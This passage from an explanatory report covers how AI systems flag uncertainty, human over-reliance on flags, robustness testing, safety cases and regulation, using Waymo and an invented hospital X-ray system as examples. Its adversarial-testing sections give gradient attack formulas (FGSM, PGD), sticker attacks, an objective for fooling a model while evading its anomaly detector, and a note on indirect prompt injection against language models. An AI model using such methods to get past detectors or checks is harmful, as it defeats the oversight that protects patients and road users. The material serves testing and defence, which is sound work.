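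Waymo could also have suspended service earlier. Its staff told a city hearing in March that they had let trips continue so that passengers would reach their destinations, and that the electricity company's estimates for restoring power had been too optimistic, The Voice of San Francisco reports. Waymo apologised for its poor communication but would not say how many extra staff it had hired for emergencies.

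#### What the critics said

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure". Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to regulate remote operations and require a backup for catastrophic failures. According to Cyprus Mail, both think companies should need further permits once their fleets pass a certain size. Koopman called the blackout a warning, since an earthquake would be much worse.

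A level 4 car is supposed to reach a minimal risk condition without human help. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith writes that a car is arguably only level 3 if it pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, until somebody answers its request for help. Smith also suggests that the system for sorting requests may have been inadequate. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so answering requests in order of arrival could leave the car at the front of a jam waiting for help while people responded to the cars stuck behind it.

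More advisers would have shortened the queue, but they would not have answered Smith's objection. They also could not help if a disaster cut the connection. If the cars could wait at the kerb instead of in the junction, a slow reply would inconvenience passengers without delaying an ambulance.

In April 2026, California adopted rules that require autonomous vehicle companies to answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds and direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The rules also set standards for training remote staff. The 30-second limit would have helped the dispatchers, but it doesn't apply to requests from the cars.

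### Trusting what the system did not flag

A flag also affects how people treat everything without one. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) tested this with news headlines in *The Implied Truth Effect*. When no headlines had warnings, people said they would consider sharing 29.8% of the false ones. When some false headlines had warnings, the figure fell to 16.1% for those but rose to 36.2% for the false headlines without warnings. Readers seem to have assumed that someone had checked the rest. Radiologists might similarly read a film less carefully if they think the software would have flagged any problem.

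Professionals also tend to follow wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists chose the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. A hospital therefore can't assume that having a radiologist sign every report means the software's silent failures will be caught.

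One remedy is for the radiologist to record an opinion before seeing the system's. This preserves an independent check but gives up some of the time the software was meant to save.

### Alarm fatigue

If too many flags are false, people stop responding to the real ones. Drew and colleagues (2014) recorded more than 2.5 million alarms in five intensive care units over 31 days for *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*. They checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms and found that 88.8% were false.

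In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton found that about 90% of people responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true. If a quarter of the alarms were true, they responded to about a quarter of them. If hospital staff did the same with the novelty detector described earlier, where only 2% of flags were correct, they would act on about one flag in 50 and miss nearly all the unfamiliar films it catches.

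People become less likely to act on flags as they receive more of them. In *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System*, Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians, who became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit. Removing a low-value flag can therefore make staff more likely to act on the rest, and a hospital should record how often staff act on each kind.

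### How to word uncertainty

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested the wording of flags in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*. They asked 404 people medical questions and showed some of them answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with the system less often and got more questions right, apparently because they followed fewer, though still some, of its wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

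An expression of doubt helps only if it appears on the answers most likely to be wrong. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou et al., 2024) found that people relied heavily on language models' answers even when these contained no expression of certainty, so people may rely on a wrong answer if the model leaves out its doubt.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that users overestimated the accuracy of models' standard explanations, and that longer explanations raised users' confidence without making the answers more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence, users became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Developers should therefore base the wording on a tested confidence score instead of leaving it to the model.

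### Choosing between the AI and the clinician

CoDoC, a system from Google researchers, decides whether to use an AI model's reading or a clinician's. It leaves the original model unchanged, unlike methods that train a model to defer. It needs only the model's scores, the clinicians' decisions and the true diagnoses for past cases. Suppose that on films with scores from 0 to 20, the model was right 99% of the time and clinicians 97%, while on films with scores from 40 to 60, the model was right 65% of the time and clinicians 85%. CoDoC would use the model's readings for the first group and the clinicians' for the second.

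Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) tested a system that defers some cases to clinicians in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*. On British mammograms, the system cut false positives by 25% compared with the usual two readers, without missing more cancers, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis, it cut false positives by 5 to 15% with three of five commercial models. These results come from past records, in which clinicians had read an ordinary mix of cases. Clinicians may perform differently when they see only the difficult ones.

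Later studies in working clinics kept a person involved in every case. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women, software marked suspicious areas and decided whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that this approach detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and reduced reading work by 44%. Follow-up results in 2026 showed that cancers appearing between screenings were no more common in the AI group, which suggests that the reduced reading did not miss more cancers.

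In a German study of 463,094 women (Eisemann et al., 2025), the flag instead came after the radiologist's own judgement. If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again. These alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, but they chose when to use it, so the groups may have differed in other ways. An alert at this stage can catch a radiologist's error without influencing the first reading.

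### What a flag should contain

A useful flag shows the problem, the part of the input it affects, what the system has already done, and what decision the person needs to make. "Low confidence" is a poor flag because the reader can't tell from it where to look or what to do. The flag should include the original image and the time it was taken, since a remote adviser looking at an old picture may give advice that is no longer safe. If other cases have the same problem, the flag should mention them too. The person also needs a way to answer "I can't tell", or they may guess.

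How much detail to give a person depends on how much time they have. Berger, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests*, had people watch driving videos and press buttons to change lane or speed. People responded about 40 milliseconds faster to a cue that named the required action than to a general warning. A car at 65 mph travels only about a metre in that time, and an interruption reduced the benefit, so a driver's alert should name the action but leave out the explanation. A radiologist has time to read a few sentences of explanation.

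The flag also needs a deadline and a default action in case nobody responds. For a bedside film at the invented hospital, it might read: "The base of the left lung is outside the picture. The visible part has no score above 50. Should we retake the film? If nobody replies within 15 minutes, this case goes to the on-call radiologist."

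## Testing with degraded, unexpected and adversarial inputs

The flag on that bedside film depends on software that correctly estimates how much lung is missing, a timer that works and a radiologist who is really on call. The hospital can check all three by sending the system bad films on purpose before any patient depends on it.

The limits that the developers wrote down supply most of the test plan.

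| Kind of test | Example | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Normal case | Sharp frontal film of a 60-year-old | Scores, no flag |
| At a limit | Film taken on the patient's 18th birthday | Scores, no flag |
| Just past a limit | Film taken the day before | No scores; ordinary queue |
| Combination | Slightly blurred film with 96% of each lung visible | Whatever radiologists decided for such films |
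| Far beyond the limits | A dog's chest | No scores; back to the radiographer |
| Fault during operation | A machine update reverses the greys at 9 a.m. | Scoring stops; films go to the radiologists |

Testers should fill in the last column before running any tests, because it is easy to decide afterwards that whatever the system did was reasonable. Hodge and colleagues also want the testers to be independent of the people who built the model.

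The software can apply an age limit exactly, but it has to estimate how much of each lung is visible. Testers therefore need many films that actually show between about 93% and 97% of each lung, to measure how often the software accepts films below the 95% limit.

A test plan based only on written limits misses situations that nobody thought of. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019) gives the example of overtaking an over-wide vehicle. If no part of the software deals with this and no requirement mentions it, testers could run every line of code and verify every requirement without testing it. The plan also needs to include rare cases that the system does support, such as an adult whose heart is on the right.

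### Combinations of conditions

Ten conditions with three levels each have 59,049 combinations, too many to run, but only 405 different pairs of levels. Each test covers 45 pairs, so about 15 well-chosen tests can include every pair. These tests catch any failure that two conditions are enough to cause. They can miss the invented car's failure to stop in time, because it required high speed, a wet road and poor visibility together.

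In the position paper *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025) propose a way to organise combinations of camera faults. They list 22 factors in five groups: manufacturing differences, ageing, usage, environment, and interactions with the rest of the car. Each factor has two or three states. For example, a lens scratch can be insignificant, tolerable or bad enough to impair detection.

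The six usage factors would give 144 combinations, but some make no sense because certain faults tend to occur together, and removing them leaves 108. The other groups have 72, 36, 12 and 24, for a total of 252 situations. The paper does not generate tests from these situations but uses them to write safety requirements, such as that the car must detect pedestrians from 50 metres in a given situation. A tester could still use the list to find situations that a set of tests misses.

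The total is small because the grids combine factors only within a group. Combining all five groups would give about 81 million situations. A scratched lens is a usage factor and a sensor saturated by a low sun is an environmental one, so no grid combines them. The method also leaves out faults that only drop or delay images, so testers would have to add the frozen camera themselves. The planned next step is to choose the most critical situations, which matters more than completing the grids.

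### Injecting faults while the system runs

Testing a self-driving car's model on damaged images shows whether the model misreads them, but not whether the car then crashes. In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) injected faults into the sensor data of Baidu's Apollo driving software as it drove in a simulator. Apollo combines cameras with LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses.

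They ran each traffic scenario first with working sensors. If Apollo drove safely, they ran it again with a fault, so any new violation was due to the fault and not to a difficult scenario. Violations included collisions, speeding, running red lights, blocking other traffic and failing to arrive.

The researchers chose the details of each fault, such as the size and position of a crack, by fuzzing, which means automatically generating large numbers of unusual inputs. The simplest fuzzers make random changes, such as cutting an X-ray file short or setting its width to zero. Testers then check that the system reports an error instead of a score. A guided fuzzer keeps the inputs that came closest to causing a failure and alters them again. The researchers' guided fuzzer favoured faults that brought the car closer in time to a collision or further from its fault-free path, and it found more violations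 than random choices did.

The table shows some of the results, averaged over ten repetitions.

| Injected fault | Violations per 100 scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mist on the camera lens | 0.2 |
| Camera tilted | 0.6 |
| Raindrops on the camera lens | 10.2 |
| Broken camera lens | 34.2 |
| LiDAR missing some beams | 60.8 |
| LiDAR tilted | 95.0 |

A tilted camera did little harm because the LiDAR data could compensate, but the cameras couldn't compensate for a tilted LiDAR, so a second sensor is not always a backup for the first. The fuzzer searched for the worst version of each fault, so these figures are not failure rates for ordinary driving.

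Some failures were hard to predict. When a colour fault tinted the image red, Apollo read green lights as red and stopped. When the tint was yellow, it read yellow lights as green and drove on.

The researchers then tried to reproduce some of the simulated violations with a real vehicle, covering the lens with paper and using cardboard boxes as other road users. On average, 60% of the violations caused by a covered lens happened again, as did 92% of those caused by a strong light that affected both kinds of sensor.

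Testers should also inject a second fault after the fallback has begun. If a car is moving to the shoulder because its front camera failed, they can disable the side camera and check that the car switches to a simpler behaviour. For a language-model agent, they can make the drug-interaction database time out and check that the agent writes "interactions not checked".

### Metamorphic testing

Most tests need a known right answer, which can be expensive to get. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the oracle problem. Metamorphic testing avoids it by comparing a system's outputs on related inputs. A simple rule has the form

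if *x*₂ is a harmless variation of *x*₁, then *f*(*x*₁) = *f*(*x*₂)

where *f* is the system. The hospital could rotate each film by one degree and flag any score that moves by more than 5 points. It would not need a radiologist's diagnosis, so it could run the test on every film in its archive. A rule can also predict a change. Blurring a film, for example, should not make the system more confident.

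It is hard to decide which changes to a test input are harmless and should leave the output the same. Flipping a chest X-ray left to right puts the heart on the wrong side, so a different output may be correct. In text, replacing "acute pain" with "sharp pain" changes the meaning from sudden to stabbing, though a thesaurus may list the adjectives as synonyms.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 such rules and ran about 560,000 tests with 36 of them on GPT-4 and two other language models. On average, 18% of the tests broke a rule. In one, GPT-4 changed its answer about whether a statement followed from a text when the researchers paraphrased the input. But when they checked 937 violations by hand, many were false alarms, mostly because the change to the input had not been harmless. The models are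 now old, but this problem lies in the rules and would remain with newer models.

Metamorphic testing also can't detect a mistake that a model makes consistently. If the chest model gives an image of a knee a score of 83 for a collapsed lung at every angle, the model passes the test.

### Corruption benchmarks

For images with known labels, developers can add damage and measure the loss of accuracy directly. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, to ImageNet photographs at five strengths each. For each corruption *c*, they compared a model's error rates *E* with those of AlexNet, a network from 2012:

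CE_*c* = Σ_*s* *E*_*s*,*c* / Σ_*s* *E*_*s*,*c*(AlexNet)

where *s* is the strength. The mean of this ratio over all 15 corruptions, written as a percentage, is the mean corruption error (mCE). AlexNet scores 100 by definition. ResNet-50, then a standard network, scored 76.7, so it made roughly three quarters as many errors.

Newer models do much better. *DINOv3* (2025) reports an ImageNet-C error of 19.6 for Meta's image model of that name and 24.1 for its predecessor. Accuracy on clean images poorly predicts ImageNet-C error. SigLIP 2 was slightly more accurate than DINOv3 on clean ImageNet photographs (89.1% against 88.4%), but its ImageNet-C error was 30.0.

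These scores no longer measure how well a model handles unfamiliar damage, because models are now trained on billions of web images, many of them blurred or compressed. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced six highly artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a picture from tiles of other pictures. One large model sorted 99.8% of clean images correctly into 16 categories, but only 24.6% of those covered with picture fragments. After training on the distortions it reached 67.4%, so the images still contained much of the information needed. The best models matched or beat the best of 19 human volunteers on most of the distortions. Vision models have become far more robust, but a hospital still can't assume that a new fault will resemble anything in their training data.

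#### Damage that looks mild

Testers who choose image corruptions by how severe they look to people can miss the ones that most affect a model. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 vision-language models in 133 corrupted settings. On questions that depended heavily on the image, severe darkening lowered accuracy by an average of 1.6 percentage points, while a mild frosted-glass blur lowered it by 8.1. The worst settings, which involved resizing or warping the image, reduced accuracy by up to 34 points. Reversing the colours reduced it by 10.1 points, which is a concern for any hospital whose X-ray files may arrive with reversed greys.

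A small loss of accuracy can also mean that the model was hardly using the image. The researchers measured this by removing the images altogether:

relative corruption error = (clean accuracy − corrupted accuracy) / (clean accuracy − accuracy with no image)

On a harder set of questions, called MMMU-Pro, one model lost at most 7.4 points in any setting, but that was enough to erase the benefit of having the images, which had added only 7.1 points. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) similarly found that moderate noise had no clear effect on GLM-5.3's accuracy on MMMU-Pro. That result may reflect how little the questions depend on the images as much as how well the model handles noise.

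Developers also can't rely on a benchmark result for the general model they started from. In tests on damaged medical images, *MoPET* (2026) found that accuracy typically fell by about 8 points. DINOv3 lost 4.5 points when adapted to medical images by one method and 29.9 by another. A hospital should test the finished system on the kinds of image damage its own machines produce.

### Adversarial inputs

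Hendrycks and Dietterich distinguish average performance over common kinds of damage from performance in the worst case. For a model *f*, an image *x* and its correct label *y*, the two measures are

average case: the mean over corruptions *c* of *P*(*f*(*c*(*x*)) = *y*)

worst case: the minimum over changes δ, with ‖δ‖ < *b*, of *P*(*f*(*x* + δ) = *y*)

where *b* limits the size of the change. An attacker looks for the worst case, so a system can pass every corruption test and still be easy to attack.

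Testers first have to define the attacker. An attacker may want any wrong answer or a particular one, such as "no tumour". Another may want the system to flag inputs needlessly, perhaps to overwhelm a robotaxi company's remote advisers. In a white-box test, the attacker knows the whole system, including its parameters. In a black-box test, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Testers also have to state which changes the attacker can make, such as changing each pixel's brightness by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

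#### How gradient attacks work

Developers train a network by calculating how its loss *L*, a measure of error, changes with each internal number. An attacker can use the same calculation to find how the loss changes with each pixel, which is the gradient ∇ₓ*L*. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) then moves every pixel by a small amount ε in whichever direction increases the loss:

*x*′ = *x* + ε × sign(∇ₓ*L*(*x*, *y*))

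Suppose an X-ray has a million pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, and a model's raw tumour score is a weighted sum of them in which every weight is 0.001 or −0.001. If an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.008, about two brightness steps, one pixel can lower the score by only 0.000008, but all of them together can lower it by 8. That could take the score from 4 to −4, and the tumour probability from 98% to 2%. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.008, so testing with random noise can't replace testing with attacks.

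Real networks are not simple sums, so the best direction changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient each time:

*x*ᵢ₊₁ = Proj(*x*ᵢ + α × sign(∇ₓ*L*(*x*ᵢ, *y*)))

Here α is the step size. Proj moves any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to that limit.

#### Stickers and altered text

An attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign can't control individual pixels in a car's camera, but can make much larger changes to a small area. Tian and colleagues cite several studies in which patches misled camera models, particularly about traffic signs. The sticker has to work from different distances and angles and in different light. Attackers can design for this by averaging the gradient over many simulated views, a technique called expectation over transformation. One photograph of a sticker is therefore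 too weak a test, and testers should film it from a moving car.

Text can't be changed by tiny amounts the way an image's brightness can, because even the smallest edit changes a whole character. An attacker can instead try many misspellings, lookalike characters and paraphrases, and keep the one that changes the output. More broadly, a web page or email that a language model reads may contain text written to redirect it. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), on Google's tests of its own model, warns that many published evaluations use fixed attacks, while a real attacker who knows the defence will adapt to it.

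### Attacking the detector as well as the model

Suppose the hospital tests its chest model with PGD. The attack fools the model on 90 of 100 films, but the detector for unfamiliar inputs flags 85 of them, which leaves five silent failures. The hospital might conclude that the detector protects it. But the attack was not trying to avoid the detector. If the detector flags films whose score *S* is at least λ, an attacker can instead maximise

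*L*(*x*′, *y*) − *k* × max(0, *S*(*x*′) − λ)

The second term penalises any film that the detector would flag, and *k* sets the weight of that penalty. The new attack might fool the model on only 70 films, but if the detector flags just 10 of these, the other 60 are silent failures. The new attack would then do much more harm to patients than the old one, even though it fools the model less often.

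A confidence threshold needs the same test. An attack that keeps raising the loss after the predicted label has changed will often make the model very confident in the wrong answer, so a rule that refers low-confidence cases may never apply.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a simpler method that defeats many detectors. The attacker picks an ordinary image from another class, then alters the target image until the model's internal features for the two nearly match. A detector that relies on those features then has little basis for telling the altered image from the ordinary one.

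#### Why earlier defences failed

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year. Seven worked mainly by making the gradient useless to an attacker, for example by adding a clean-up step that can't be differentiated. The models were still vulnerable, but standard attacks, which rely on the gradient, failed. The researchers ran the clean-up step as normal, then calculated the gradient as if the step had done nothing. This was accurate enough because the step barely changed the image. With this and similar methods, they broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

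Their paper lists signs that a test is too weak. One is that a single-step attack succeeds more often than one with many steps. Another is that an attack with no limit on its changes still fails on some images, even though an attacker who can replace the entire image should always succeed.

Researchers then began to test their defences with attacks designed for them. Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues broke all 13 defences they examined, though nearly all had been through such tests. The original researchers had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The attacks that worked were usually simpler. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully automate this kind of testing, so a hospital should ask who tried to break a product and how long they spent on it.

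The permitted changes matter too. *Auto-ART* (2026) found that testing several kinds of change exposed failures that a test of one kind had hidden.

#### What robustness costs

The main defence to survive the 2018 tests was adversarial training, in which developers attack the model throughout training and teach it the right answers for the altered images. This training makes models less accurate on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss of accuracy for models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every model against the same four attacks, together called AutoAttack.

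On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the most robust model correctly classifies 93.6% of ordinary images and 75.28% of images altered by AutoAttack, when the attack can change each pixel by up to 8 brightness steps. The best ordinary model correctly classifies 99.5% of ordinary images, so the robust model makes about 13 times as many mistakes on them. The 75.28% figure may be too high, since an attack designed for this model might fool it more often than AutoAttack does.

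The table gives averages over all the leaderboard's models, which date from 2018 to 2024.

| Images | Largest change per pixel | Best ordinary model, ordinary images | Robust models, ordinary images | Robust models, attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 99.5% | 87.5% | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 8/255 | 96.1% | 66.6% | 32.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 91.0% | 73.1% | 46.7% |

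Robust models are less accurate than ordinary models on unaltered images, partly because many of them use weaker designs. On CIFAR-10, the average gap was 12.0 points, but it fell to 7.6 when robust models were compared with ordinary models of the same or similar design. Whether robustness is worth the lost accuracy depends on who can alter the inputs. A hospital that receives films directly from its own machines may gain more from securing its network than from adversarial training, but a service that accepts photographs from anyone can't keep out altered images by securing its network.

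### Scoring the whole system

Developers often summarise these tests with a single accuracy figure, which can make the more dangerous system look better. The table shows invented results for two versions of a car's software, tested in the same 1,000 simulated runs that mix normal conditions and injected faults. In each run, the car has 1.5 seconds to flag a wrong reading of the road ahead, and any flag starts the fallback.

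| Outcome | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Right, unflagged | 920 | 850 |
| Right, flagged (needless flag) | 20 | 70 |
| Wrong, flagged in time | 14 | 66 |
| Wrong, flagged too late | 6 | 2 |
| Wrong, never flagged | 40 | 12 |
| Fallback reached its intended end state | 31 of 40 | 131 of 138 |

Version A is more accurate, with 94% of its readings right against 92% for Version B. But a flag that arrives too late to help should count as a silent failure, so A has 46 silent failures and B has 14. B avoids 32 silent failures but raises 50 more needless flags. It is the better choice if one silent failure does more harm than about 1.6 needless flags, which is very likely for a car.

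The last row tests the fallback rather than the detector. A car can flag a blinded camera in half a second and still respond badly by stopping in a fast lane. Testers should record where every car ended up, including those that started the fallback needlessly, because an unnecessary stop can also cause a collision.

Before choosing B, the developers should lower A's flagging threshold until it also gives 70 needless flags. If A then has as few silent failures as B, its only problem was the threshold. They also need to break the results down by condition, since 14 silent failures in light fog need a different fix from 14 spread over every kind of weather.

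### What it means to find no failures

A system that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all 300 of 300 independent tests. Testers who see no failures in 300 such tests can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%.

For a failure rate *p* and *n* independent tests, the chance of no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

To support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 tests without a failure. A single failure in 300 tests raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%. To keep the limit at 1% with one failure, the testers would have needed about 474 tests.

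Tests can easily fail to be independent of each other or of the system's development. Three hundred frames from one video of one street are closer to one test than to 300. Tests that developers have used to find and fix bugs are no longer fair evidence, because the developers have fitted the system to them, so they need new tests for the final measurement.

The limit applies only to the mixture of conditions that the testers sampled. If 297 of the 300 runs were in clear weather and three in snow, the result is almost no evidence of how the car performs in snow, since a car that failed in 63% of snowy runs would still have a 5% chance of passing all three. Supporting a 1% limit separately in each of the 252 camera situations would take about 75,600 runs. Testers can reduce this by concentrating on situations that are common or dangerous, but they then have to weight the results by how often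 each situation occurs to estimate an overall rate.

If 300 attempts with one attack all fail, that attack probably succeeds less than 1% of the time on similar inputs. The rule gives no such limit for other attacks. A better one might succeed every time, as happened with several of the defences that passed their original tests.

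## Approving release and monitoring the system in use

Test results alone do not show whether a system is safe enough to use. A safety case is a written argument that connects a result such as "no failures in 300 runs" to the harm that a patient or pedestrian might suffer. It starts with a claim about the whole system, divides that claim into smaller ones, and gives an argument and evidence for each.

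These arguments are hard to write for AI systems. According to Adelard, developers rarely specify exactly how a model should behave, and its decision-making is opaque, so it is difficult to predict how it might cause harm. Adelard recommends analysing the whole system, including its operators, before the AI component.

### A safety case for the X-ray system

The invented hospital wants to claim that sorting films by the system's scores won't make patients with urgent conditions wait dangerously long. All the evidence in the table is invented.

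| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable films get no scores | The file checks and content model stop them | None of 600 unsuitable films got a score |
| Most urgent films move up the queue | The hospital's own past films are a fair test | 372 of 400 films with a collapsed lung scored above 50 |
| Radiologists read the urgent films it misses within 4 hours (weakest link) | Radiologists still read every film | In a four-week trial in June, the longest wait for a low-scoring film was 3 hours 40 minutes |
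| The hospital can manage without the system | The old queue, in date order, still works | Two unannounced shutdowns caused no backlog |

The system misses 7% of collapsed lungs. If two patients a week have one, about seven patients a year will stay in the ordinary queue, where they now wait behind every false alarm. Their safety depends on the third claim, and the only evidence for it comes from one summer month, when the margin was 20 minutes. Winter brings more patients and more staff illness. A rule that moves any film to the top of the queue after two hours would strengthen this claim, whereas further tests of the model would not.

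A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. The hospital should therefore ask someone to look for evidence against each claim in its safety case.

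### Who decides on release

The developer knows the system best but also gains most from releasing it. At the hospital, the medical director should decide whether to release it, because they are responsible for the patients. A radiologist and an engineer who neither built nor chose the system should each be able to block the release.

The people approving a release should write down what would block it before they see the test results, because people find reasons to excuse a failure once there is a launch date. At this hospital, the release should not go ahead if any claim lacks evidence, if nobody has found the cause of a known silent failure, or if staff have never tried the fallback on a busy day. It should also wait if the supplier has changed the software since the tests, or if nobody has time to review the monitoring data.

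Approval should be provisional. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how the company monitors its cars after approval to check that they still meet the measures it used to approve them. The hospital can do the same by choosing a measurement for each claim, such as the longest wait for a low-scoring film, and deciding in advance what value would lead it to reconsider approval.

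### What the rules require

Regulators and courts can enforce a binding duty, while companies can choose whether to follow a voluntary standard unless a contract with a customer requires it.

#### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants and many AI medical devices. It requires these systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. Providers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions. The article sets no maximum error rate, and it mentions fail-safe plans only as one possible way to achieve robustness.

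According to the AI Act's *Recital 75*, such plans can let a system "safely interrupt its operation" when it meets certain anomalies or leaves predetermined boundaries. Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties, and this one leaves the provider to set the boundaries. Interrupting operation is not always safe, as the cars that stopped on the elevated road in Wuhan showed.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and the later one is for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. EU medical-device law already binds the X-ray system's manufacturer.

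European standards are supposed to turn "appropriate" into something a developer can test. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing them. Once the European Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it will be legally presumed to meet the matching duty. The work missed its original deadline of April 2025, and in October 2025 the two bodies adopted measures to speed it up, aiming to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. The first draft to reach public consultation dealt with quality management rather than robustness.

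#### Standards for vehicles

ISO 21448, from 2022, deals with harm a system causes when nothing in it has broken, as when a camera works but its software misreads a row of cones. It sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers have to reduce the risk from known hazards to an acceptable level and search for unknown ones, but they set their own criteria for what is acceptable.

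ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this approach to AI and covers the choice of training data and the safety argument. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case and measurements that would show if one of the case's claims had become false. It sets no pass mark for driving. Philip Koopman, who criticised Waymo over the San Francisco blackout, was its principal author.

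These are all voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. A driverless car's software doesn't need approval from a US federal agency before release, though California requires a permit. Federal law does require a manufacturer that finds a safety defect to recall the product. Companies often call recalls voluntary, as Waymo did in November 2026, but when NHTSA (2026) acknowledged an earlier Waymo recall by letter, it described the recall as conducted "pursuant to Federal law".

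#### US guidance for medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most AI medical devices before sale. Its guidance on predetermined change control plans, finalised in December 2024, explains how a manufacturer can get future changes approved in advance. The manufacturer describes each planned change, how it will test the change and what could go wrong. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices recommends a plan for monitoring performance in use.

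The guidance is not binding, but manufacturers must report a death or serious injury that their device may have caused or contributed to, generally within 30 days. This requirement works poorly for silent failures. If a patient deteriorates while their film waits in the queue, staff may blame a busy night and never check the score.

| Document | Binding? | Measurable limit |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, from 2027 or 2028 | None |
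| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | No | The developer sets it |
| UL 4600 | No | The developer sets it |
| FDA guidance on planned changes | No | The manufacturer proposes it |
| FDA reporting rule | Yes | 30 days |

The only fixed number in the table is a deadline for paperwork. UN Regulation No. 157 is more specific, giving a driver at least 10 seconds to take over the car, but it doesn't limit how often a system may misread the road either. General rules can hardly set such a limit, because an error rate that is tolerable for sorting a queue would be far too high for steering. This means a company can comply with a standard by meeting a weak limit it set for itself, so a buyer should ask for the limit as well as the certificate.

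### Monitoring after release

The hospital should count flags by cause, machine and time of day. A total of 24 flags a day may look normal even if blur flags from one X-ray machine have tripled.

Monitoring should also track the mix of inputs. In the earlier example, the system was right on 85% of department films and 60% of bedside films. If a flu outbreak raises the bedside share from 20% to 35%, overall accuracy falls from 80% to about 76%, even though the model is no worse at reading either kind of film.

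Errors that doctors later confirm, for example with a CT scan, are the most direct evidence, but they come to light late and are a biased sample. Patients whose films look clear rarely have a CT scan, so the hospital will seldom discover the cases that both the system and the radiologist missed. Inconsistent records make the count even less reliable, as Tesla found with its crashes in poor visibility.

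#### Testing for drift

Drift is a distribution shift that develops during use. A two-sample test can detect it by comparing recent inputs with a reference set. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for one quantity at a time. If *F*(*x*) is the share of values at or below *x*, the test measures the largest gap between the two sets:

*D* = max over *x* of |*F*_reference(*x*) − *F*_recent(*x*)|

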